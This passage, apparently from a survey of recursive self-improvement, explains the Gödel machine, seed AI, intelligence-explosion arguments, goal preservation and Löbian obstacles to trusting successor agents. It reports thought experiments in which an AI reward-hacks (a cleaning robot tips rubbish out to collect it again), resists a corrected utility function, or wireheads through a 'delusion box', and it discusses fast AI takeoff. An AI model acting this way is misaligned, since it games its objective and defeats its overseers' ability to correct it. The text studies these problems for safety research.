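The proof doesn't assign a number to either utility. But the second step doesn't follow automatically, because a proof technique can read the machine's inputs, and Schmidhuber points out that it may produce different proofs at different times. The third step depends on the task. If settling Goldbach's conjecture at time t earns a reward of 1/t, an earlier result is worth more. In other environments, finishing sooner may earn no extra reward, and then the target theorem is false even though the rewrite does no harm.

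Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine accepts any rewrite that it can prove won't make things worse. He applies it to an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent can't work out the best route in time, but it can prove that it should set off now. It rewrites only that part of its plan and leaves the exact route and tomorrow's plans for later. Limited rewrites like this one are often easier to justify than a complete redesign.

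In another easy case, the machine starts with AIXItl as its solver and can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. It would earn nothing during AIXItl's long set-up phase, so a short proof can show that it is better to interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

Rewrites can also change how the machine divides its time between solver and searcher, or have the solver carry out experiments to learn about its surroundings. They can lead to new hardware too. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first 10 building a faster computer. If it receives no reward in those years and a steady reward otherwise, building the computer increases its total reward when the yearly reward rises by more than a ninth, because the remaining 90 years then bring more than 100 years would have with the old computer.

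### The global optimality theorem

A program that accepts any improvement over its present state can end up worse off than one that waits, because a small improvement might rule out a much larger one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to show that the Gödel machine avoids this mistake. The theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent and that its axioms can express the utility function. Under these assumptions, if the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

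The proof compares the machine's two choices at time t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or to continue searching. The utility of continuing already includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

The last step of the argument requires the system to be sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency isn't enough, because consistent axioms can still lead to false theorems, as they did in the weather program. If the environment axioms contain a mistake, the Gödel machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and then run it. The machine also has no counterpart to the success-story algorithm's stack of old values, so it has no guaranteed way to undo a rewrite that turns out badly.

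"Globally optimal" also means only that a rewrite is the best choice available to this machine with its present searcher, even if a much better program exists. Suppose that running candidate A now is worth 80 points and that another possible rewrite, B, is worth 100. If the searcher would find B fairly soon, continuing to search might be worth 90 after allowing for the delay, and A fails the test. If the searcher would need longer than the machine's life to find B, continuing might be worth only 60, and A passes. A machine with a poor searcher therefore accepts rewrites that a machine with a better searcher would reject.

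This comparison makes target theorems harder to prove than they first appear. To show that A is better than continuing, the searcher must prove an upper limit on what its own future search could achieve, without knowing what it will find. Schmidhuber's two easy cases avoid this problem. When a subroutine becomes twice as fast, the same future search appears on both sides of the inequality, so its value matters much less. When pressing the lever already brings the maximum reward, no later discovery can beat it. Many interesting rewrites, such as a new learning method with different strengths from the old one, have neither advantage.

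### One test for every level of improvement

The fully rewritable weather program had no way to detect that a new test was harmful. The target theorem addresses this problem by counting all reward until the end of the machine's life. If a rewrite removes the need for proofs and lets harmful changes through later, the resulting losses lower the left side of the inequality. With sound axioms, the machine can't prove that such a rewrite is useful.

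The same reasoning covers changes to the searcher, to the way the searcher improves itself, and so on. A proof that a rewrite is useful takes into account the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta levels into one. A Gödel machine applies one test to every kind of change, so it doesn't need the separate population for each level that his 1987 design needed.

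The test itself can change, however. After the first rewrite, the acceptance rule is whatever switchprog left in place, which need not involve proofs. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to keep the searcher and only speed up parts of it or change the order in which it tries proofs. But if all the reward comes from repeating one simple action, the machine may delete the searcher to save time. If the rewrite keeps a searcher, the old machine has to prove that acting on the new searcher's theorems will be useful, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

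The machine can also change its utility function and its axioms. It might add a theorem it has proved to its axioms, so that later proofs can start from it. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is useful according to the old one. Suppose a switchprog would install a utility function that always returns a million points. The machine would then have no reason to do anything, so it would collect less of the reward that the old function counts, and it could not prove the rewrite useful. A faster function that leads to the same behaviour could pass this test.

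This rule preserves whatever utility function the builders wrote, including its mistakes. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up may prove that it should tip the rubbish out and collect it again to earn more reward. It would then reject a corrected utility function that stopped this behaviour, because the change would lower its utility as measured by the old one.

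### Improvements the machine must ignore

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will never make some useful rewrites because it can't prove they are useful. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Suppose a rewrite saves time by skipping a calculation that matters only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true but the machine's axioms can't prove it, the machine may never be able to justify the rewrite, even though it would work every time.

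One can also construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber cites Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which describes problems that have no fastest program, and Rice's theorem. He considers these cases artificial and argues that results about infinite classes of functions have little bearing on a machine that deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

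A more practical limit is the time needed to find a proof, which may exceed the machine's remaining life. The initial proof searcher has the large constants of universal search, so even a fairly short proof technique could take too long to find. A successful rewrite could reduce these constants, which is the machine's main advantage over Hutter's algorithms, but the initial searcher has to find that rewrite first. At the end of his paper, Schmidhuber asks which generally useful theorems the builders should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them.

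Schmidhuber replies to worries about unprovable improvements that humans can't do much without a proof either. Humans can't prove such improvements, but they often adopt changes they have only tested. A programmer might use the shortcut based on Goldbach's conjecture after checking it on billions of even numbers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that borrows the name, also tests its changes instead of proving them. A Gödel machine can use test results through its axioms about probability, but it must still prove that those results make the rewrite worth running.

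### What Steunebrink built

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, set out to build a working Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber described the project in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). They found the original design hard to turn into code. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps without showing which instructions the machine will execute at those steps. The target theorem mentions switchbit but not switchprog, the program that the bit triggers. The design is also unclear about how the machine should store its model of the environment.

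To solve these problems, they used continuations, the descriptions of remaining work that 3-Lisp gives to its reflective procedures. The new utility function takes a state and a continuation, adds the expected reward in that state to the utility of whatever follows the next instruction, and repeats this until nothing is left to execute. In slightly simplified notation, the new target theorem is:

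u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run scheduler})

The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher, so the right side again represents continuing as before. Both sides use the formula u from the machine's present state. If the machine instead used the formula from the state it was evaluating, the rewrite that always returns a million points could pass under its own formula.

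Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to look for a target theorem. The searcher can derive theorems from the axioms and check whether any has the right form. It can also start with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimization that compilers already use, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until it can show which is better or time t has passed.

Researchers working on the Gödel machine argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of computing time, perhaps half, which a computer twice as fast makes up for. They also warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will turn itself into a poor program.

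By 2011 they had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own programming language, to run the solver, searcher and scheduler. They called the full Gödel machine an ongoing effort and knew of no earlier complete implementation. Their 2012 chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* was still titled "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation".

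Steunebrink gave a further account in October 2013, in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was advising on the project. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser 2013) reports that the virtual machine, called Sleight, was running. A program on Sleight could inspect and change its own code, variables and remaining work. It could cripple itself but not crash Sleight. Sleight divided execution into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two, so on an ordinary desktop computer a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself.

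Sleight also avoided 3-Lisp's tower of interpreters by using a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, which Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". The interpreter moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from it, and moves down by putting its current state on the stack. Steunebrink preferred this to an endless tower, in which the meaning of each level depends on the level above it and never reaches a foundation.

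The proof side was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding an exact description of how Sleight executes instructions, for use by a program running on Sleight. This description corresponds to the hardware axioms, and without it the searcher can't prove what a rewrite would do. He didn't yet know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are normally designed for data that doesn't change while they run, but a Gödel machine's prover reasons about a running program that includes the prover. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a rewrite that a machine had proved useful and then carried out.

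Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not very optimistic about programming a Gödel machine, starting it and waiting for results. He thought people might have to raise such systems as they raise children, with regular tests and corrections, and he was working on both approaches. The second had already led to a design for a machine that starts from a small seed and improves by modelling itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, presented this design in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013).

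## Seed AI, a program built to redesign itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a program that would improve its own code the way an engineer improves a machine. In September 1998, he announced a half-finished text on the idea, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). In a mailing-list message the next year, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and the AI's overall architecture. The AI would use each gain in intelligence for the next redesign, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent the means to build better hardware.

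Yudkowsky developed the proposal in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), a long document for the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is a more academic version. Both start from the view that a program gains little from access to its own code until it has some intelligence to apply. In a February 2002 message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into making the AI "Friendly", his word for benevolent.

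### Five levels, from code to deliberation

The 2002 paper divides a mind into five levels, each built from the one below:

- code
- sensory modalities, which represent things such as images and sounds
- concepts, which the mind forms from sensory experience
- thoughts, which are structures of concepts
- deliberation, which is a sequence of thoughts that solves a problem

In an earlier message, Yudkowsky (2001) used the phrase "green hotdog" to show how the middle levels work together. The concept "hotdog" produces an image in the visual modality, "green" changes its colour, and the finished image is the thought. He argued that earlier AI programs had only the outer structure of such thoughts. They stored a word like "hamburger" as a label but had no way to produce an image of a hamburger or recognize one.

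To redesign itself, the AI would have to connect these levels. Brian Cantwell Smith had found that a program can read all of its code without learning what any line is for. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to know the code's purpose too, and to see, for example, that two pieces of code both implement a stack, although one uses an array and the other a linked list. At a later stage, it would trace a fault, such as slow recall of a concept, to the algorithm responsible, then invent and test a replacement.

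Yudkowsky expected a mind that can edit itself to have several advantages over a human one. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because they have no sense organ for code and must work everything out through abstract reasoning. An AI could have a sensory modality for code, and might then program better than people even while its general intelligence was below theirs. It could also work through long, repetitive tasks without getting bored, and observe parts of its thinking that people can't observe in themselves, such as how it forms memories.

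Hardware was another advantage. By his figures, the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to the primate norm, over five million years of human evolution. He assumed that computer power doubles every 18 months, a rate at which a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years.

He also thought a designer could make several changes at once that help only in combination, which is very hard for evolution. One Avida population got through a harmful step on its way to EQU only by luck, but a designer can plan for such a step.

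### How much Yudkowsky specified

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message about the order of work, starts with getting each part to run alone. The second goal is a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers plan in every detail but general-purpose machinery produces. The programmers would then write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is useful, to see whether the AI forms it again. In the hardest test of this kind, the AI has to form the concept of number by itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe somewhere between these points. Heuristics that improve other heuristics, as in Eurisko, would run in the background throughout.

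The programmers would write the early versions in Flare, a planned programming language. Later the AI would rewrite itself in machine code, and from then on the programmers' work would be more like teaching than programming.

A seed AI may change any part of itself, and both the programmers and the AI propose changes. The acceptance rule is the least developed of the answers to the three questions. At first the AI would improve small components, using clear performance measures that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky gave no comparable test for changes to the whole mind, where a gain in one ability may weaken another.

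The message also leaves out how the AI stores and retrieves memories and how its sensory modalities work, all of which it needs before its first thought. The 2002 paper describes what the levels do but gives no algorithms for them, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that his account was "descriptive rather than constructive". He planned to start building once the institute found the money. No seed AI resulted, and an AI Alignment Forum entry last updated in 2020 listed none in existence.

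Four years after the paper, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed. He still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence, a much smaller claim than that it could guide someone building an AI.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving if its results build on one another while whatever produces them stays the same. His example is human culture, where each discovery makes further discoveries easier, but the brains that make them have hardly changed in 50,000 years. The weather program's monthly routine is also weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the results also improve whatever produces them.

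This doesn't make strong self-improvement fast. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to contribute much less than its programmers, and he set out four stages in how its improvements would lead to others:

1. The AI applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more, like a compiler that speeds up code.
2. It searches for improvements, but each further gain takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took.
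3. It always has more possible improvements in view than it can carry out, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
4. Some of its own improvements make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

Beyond these stages, progress could continue without people if the improvements available at one level are enough to lift the AI to a level where it can see further improvements. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, in which the size of the effect depends on the spacing and hardly at all on the first push. In 2002 he said that nobody knew at what level progress would begin to continue without people, or how fast it would then be.

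### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

More than ten years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the domino question quantitative. An AI can invest its thinking in better algorithms or more hardware, which let it think better, and then invest that improved thinking in the same way. Yudkowsky asks how large the return on each round is.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. With k below 1, the reaction levels off. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons,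 the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For self-improvement, k is the size of each gain relative to the previous one, like r in the formula for Good's machines. Yudkowsky describes three cases.

Search problems usually get harder so quickly that the return on work grows only as the logarithm of the work done. A million units of work would then return about 14 units (using the natural logarithm), and adding those 14 to the next round of work would raise the return by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, so k is below 1 and self-improvement stops almost at once.

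The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up this growth, and no single AI accounts for much of it.

When k is well above 1 and returns come quickly, each improvement the AI makes enables a larger one. The AI rewrites its software or obtains far more computing power within a short time, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

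Yudkowsky defends the third case. His main evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Returns on brain improvements therefore did not shrink in the way the first case requires. He adds that people achieved all their economic growth without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could make such changes to itself.

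The evolutionary evidence comes from one lineage, and Yudkowsky calls this short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". It also reflects how hard the improvements were for natural selection, and they may be easier or harder for an engineer. The second point shows that an AI has an option people lacked, but not how much that option would help. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a "hard takeoff", in which an AI passes human intelligence without much further human help. By 2013 he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

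### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly improve a set of tools by using them on one another until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

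Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart had understood the potential of computers years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

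Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the rest. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help produce later ones. It shrinks when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. He argued that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily.

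Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He used this to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The team's tools never altered the brains of the people who designed them, so in his 2002 paper's terms the project was only weakly self-improving. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from early wins than teams of people with tools would.

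Their disagreement depends largely on how much of its own development an AI does. Doubling the AI's output speeds up the work by only 1% if it does 1% of the work, but by 90% if it does 90%. Engelbart's history supports Hanson's view of how tools improve, but it can't settle what happens when the tool does most of the designing.

Both men also cited Eurisko in the debate. Yudkowsky said that its improvements led to too few further improvements, and that it lacked the insight that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson defended the lesson Lenat had drawn, that programs learn slowly because they know too little and that architecture matters less than researchers think. After Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. If Hanson is right, a cleverly designed seed AI would still have to acquire a lot of knowledge, and others might acquire it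 just as fast.

Eurisko's history fits parts of both readings. The program began to find useful heuristics after Lenat split its code into small slots, a single insight about representation of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. But Lenat reached that insight after years of watching edits fail, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### Why a program would keep its goals

A fast seed AI would leave people little time to correct its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), Yudkowsky described the features he thought a benevolent AI would need. In a message on milestones that August, he wrote that the structure that keeps the AI Friendly must be complete before the AI rewrites itself in machine code or shows real creativity in thinking about itself.

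The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in papers from 2007 and 2008 that a self-improving system will protect its utility function. Such a system judges every action, including a change to itself, by its current function. If a system that values books changed its function to value burning them, its future self would destroy books. The current function gives that outcome a very low score, so the system rejects the change and tries to stop others from making it. The Gödel machine also judges a new utility function by its current one.

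In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro described three exceptional cases in which a system might change its own utility function. The function can refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system only while the function is zero everywhere. A system short of memory might delete parts of its function that it expects never to need. And a system might gain from adding a desire for revenge, even one that would use up its resources, if an enemy can see the change and decides not to attack.

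Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring tested related ideas in 2011 on idealized agents with unlimited computing power, modelled on AIXI. In one paper, the agent chooses both its next action and the code it will run afterwards, and the environment can read that code. In their "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers the highest possible reward forever if the agent replaces itself with a trivial program. An agent that maximizes reward accepts, giving up all its intelligence but in a sense keeping its goal, since the reward still arrives.

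In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau gave agents a "delusion box", which can replace what they observe with anything they like. Agents that seek reward, try to reach a goal defined by their observations or try to predict their observations all use the box, because their goals concern their inputs, and controlling those is easier than changing the world. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it put there itself. Omohundro's book-loving system avoids the problem only if its function counts actual books rather than the sight of them.

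Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter made Omohundro's argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They compared three ways for an agent to calculate the value of a change. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and can earn 0.6 points per step by cleaning. It could instead install a utility function that gives 1 point per step whatever happens, and then stand still.

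| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Install the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: by whatever function it will have then | 6 | 10 | changes its goal |
| Ignorant: by its present function, assuming its later actions will still follow that function | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic: by its present function, predicting how the change will alter its actions | 6 | 0 | keeps its goal |

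The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal and may do so by accident. Everitt and his co-authors proved that a realistic agent's later versions continue to act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite that function, as long as its behaviour remains equally good by the original one.

The proof assumes that the agent can't rewrite its beliefs, always finds the best action, and correctly predicts the effects of each change given those beliefs. It also assumes that changing the utility function affects the world only through the agent's later actions. This excludes Omohundro's revenge case, where the enemy reacts to the change itself. A real program would have to work out what its successor will do. If it relies on proof, Löb's theorem limits how far it can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

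## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The proof by Everitt and his co-authors assumes that an agent can predict what its successor will do, but a program that builds something more capable than itself usually can't do this in detail. If it could work out all its successor's decisions in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. So it has to trust the successor on more general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), call this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

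A program might trust a successor that acts only on what it has proved. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled agents of this kind and asked whether one would approve a successor with the same decision rule and goals. They found that the simplest version of such an agent would not.

### Two registers and a successor

In one example, the goal is to set two registers to numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Agent A1 can set the registers itself or build agent A0 to do it. Each agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve the goal. A1 looks for proofs in a formal system T1, and A0 in a formal system T0.

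A1 could easily find the answer, 2 and 6, but the same reasoning has to work for problems that only A0 can solve. A1 must therefore justify building A0 without knowing which numbers A0 will choose. It could argue like this:

1. A0 sets the registers to a pair of numbers only if T0 proves that the pair achieves the goal.
2. So whichever pair A0 chooses, T0 proves that its sum is 8 and its product is 12.
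3. Whatever T0 proves is true.
4. So the pair that A0 chooses has the sum 8 and the product 12.

A1 can read the first step in A0's code, and the second follows from it. The third is an extra principle. If A1 already had A0's proof, it could repeat the proof in its own system and wouldn't need the principle. But A1 can establish only that A0 will have some proof before it acts, so it needs an axiom that if T0 proves a statement, the statement is true.

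### Löb's theorem

The simplest arrangement would be for both agents to use the same system, T. Then T would need to prove, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ, φ is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 what happens when a system that contains enough arithmetic proves this about even one statement:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

A system can therefore vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it can prove φ anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

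1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the axiom "φ is false" to T, and call the larger system S. S can prove that T doesn't prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. If S contained a contradiction, T could prove φ by showing that its denial leads to that contradiction. S can follow this reasoning too. Since S has proved that T doesn't prove φ, it can conclude that S is consistent.
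4. S has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S must be inconsistent.
5. The denial of φ therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves φ.

Suppose A1 uses T and has the principle for every statement, including the statement that 1 times 1 is 12. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that statement and every other, so A1 can justify setting the registers to any numbers. Limiting the agents' memory and time doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of the theorem also holds for programs with those limits.

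### A chain that runs out

If A1's system, T1, is stronger than A0's system, T0, it can include the principle that whatever T0 proves is true. T1 can be T0 with this principle added as axioms. A1 can then approve A0, but A0 can approve only a successor whose system is weaker than T0.

If the first agent uses a system with 100 such layers of trust, it can start a chain of at most 100 successors, and each of them can prove less than the agent that built it. Adding a system that trusts all the numbered systems doesn't make the chain endless. The first successor of an agent using that system has to use one of the numbered systems, perhaps number 1,000,000, and each later successor has to use a lower-numbered one until the chain ends at zero.

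Because of the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself, which should be the easiest successor to trust. This failure is more basic than the usual limit of proof-based designs, which always miss some safe changes because those changes lack a proof.

### Ways round the obstacle within logic

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next. System n trusts system n + 1 unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular n, an agent can check by calculation whether n encodes such a proof and, if it doesn't, approve a successor that uses system n + 1.

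However, the systems are unsound. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that if each system in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, all of them prove something false about ordinary numbers. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that it needn't press the button now. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

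In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the world. In their logical model, naive designs either procrastinate or run into the Löbian obstacle.

An unsound system can still be safe for some goals if it is consistent. Suppose it proves that the registers will never hold a wrong pair of numbers. If its axioms describe the machine correctly and a wrong pair does appear, the system can show this with a finite calculation, contradicting its own theorem. A consistent system is therefore right when it proves that something never happens. The button is different because no finite calculation shows that nobody will ever press it.

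Another technique from the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified whole number κ. The system contains the principle that if it proves a statement about κ, the statement holds for κ − 1, when κ is above zero. Suppose an agent wants to show that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. Its own action takes one step. Its successor, which uses the same system, will act only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after that. From this, the first agent can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after its own, but its own step brings the total to κ.

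The successor's system is no weaker than the agent's, so the chain of successors doesn't have to end. But the agent has to express its goal in terms of κ, which doesn't correspond to anything in its environment, and its proof doesn't cover what happens after κ steps.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simpler problem. A program should accept chocolate when offered it, and should accept only successors that will also do so, however long the chain. An obvious rule is to accept a successor if the program's proof system proves that every chain starting with that successor accepts chocolate. A program with this rule can't prove that it meets the standard itself. Such a proof would imply that the proof system never wrongly approves a program that refuses chocolate, so the system would have proved its own consistency.

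Payor instead calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in the same sense. The program can prove that it is good, because it is coded to accept a successor only after finding such a proof. It can therefore accept a copy of itself.

The new standard doesn't cover whether the proofs are true, so anyone who wants to conclude that the whole chain accepts chocolate must still assume that the system is sound. The method is also fragile. In Payor's example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although the extra step seems harmless. Payor also notes that the idea had appeared on a forum at least 13 years earlier.

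### Trust in degrees

Löb's theorem concerns systems that accept a statement completely once they have proved it. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle says, for every statement φ and all rational numbers a and b:

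if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(φ) < b ) = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

The sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 0.5" shows why the principle uses limits. If the system gave it a probability below 0.5, such as 0.3, it would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it a probability of 1. If it gave the sentence a probability above 0.5, such as 0.7, it would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it 0. The only value left is exactly 0.5. The system avoids a contradiction there because it is certain that the probability is within any margin of 0.5, however small, but uncertain whether it is below 0.5.

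Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist, but no computer can calculate them.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly for practical use. It treats each mathematical statement like a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The share's price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Simulated traders look for patterns in the prices, and the algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

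One consequence is a form of self-trust. Suppose the algorithm now assigns a probability of 10% to the claim that some distant digit of pi is 7. If all it learns is that next month, after more calculation, it will assign the claim at least 95%, then it should assign about 95% now. It can adopt its later self's level of confidence without having to prove that the later self is never wrong.

This holds only in the limit, as the algorithm runs longer and longer, and early prices can be almost anything. It also concerns beliefs, but a tiling agent must trust its successor's actions. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about actions for an agent that uses logical induction. In the long run, this agent prefers its own choices to any sequence of actions a fast program could write out in advance, but only for a fixed number of steps. The result doesn't cover a rival program that reacts to its surroundings,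 as most useful successors would. The agent also gets no feedback on rewrites it doesn't make, so it may never correct a mistaken view of them.

### Tiling without proof

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport replace proof with expected utility. They define trust this way: one agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, when it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent given the chance. They ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility trusts itself.

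Many such agents don't. Suppose somebody who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they pay it $100 if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

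Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for a rewrite. The agent pays because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. It can already choose to do anything a self-modification would make it do. But this agent has no later decisions to trust, because it has already made them all, and no realistic agent could do that.

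In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chooses each response separately, which can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. So it presses red, even though it would get more by pressing green both times and would force its other choice to be green if it could.

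The main theorem therefore assumes that the agent faces no such trap. It also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes one later response and has no other effects. Under these assumptions, forcing a later response is worth no more than letting the later self choose the best one. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same rule, and it expects this rule to do as well as the best choice. It therefore gains nothing by interfering, even though it doesn't know what the later self will choose.

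Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weakest assumption, which is that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its best later choice, even though it doesn't know what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that met this requirement could almost predict its successor in detail, which Vingean reflection was supposed to avoid.

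Logical induction might give an agent more realistic beliefs, but it is hard to combine with updateless decision-making. An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs are nearly arbitrary.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent underestimates its best later choice by at most 0.1 units of utility, a self-modification can look at most 0.1 units better than leaving things alone. Under further assumptions, this error, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The agent could still occasionally make a large error, and a single one could lead it to make a harmful change it can't reverse. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees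 all the consequences.

### Whether the obstacle binds the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher is in much the same position as A1. Its target theorem must account for every rewrite that the new searcher later approves. To prove that these rewrites will be useful, the machine seems to need the principle that anything its own system proves is true.

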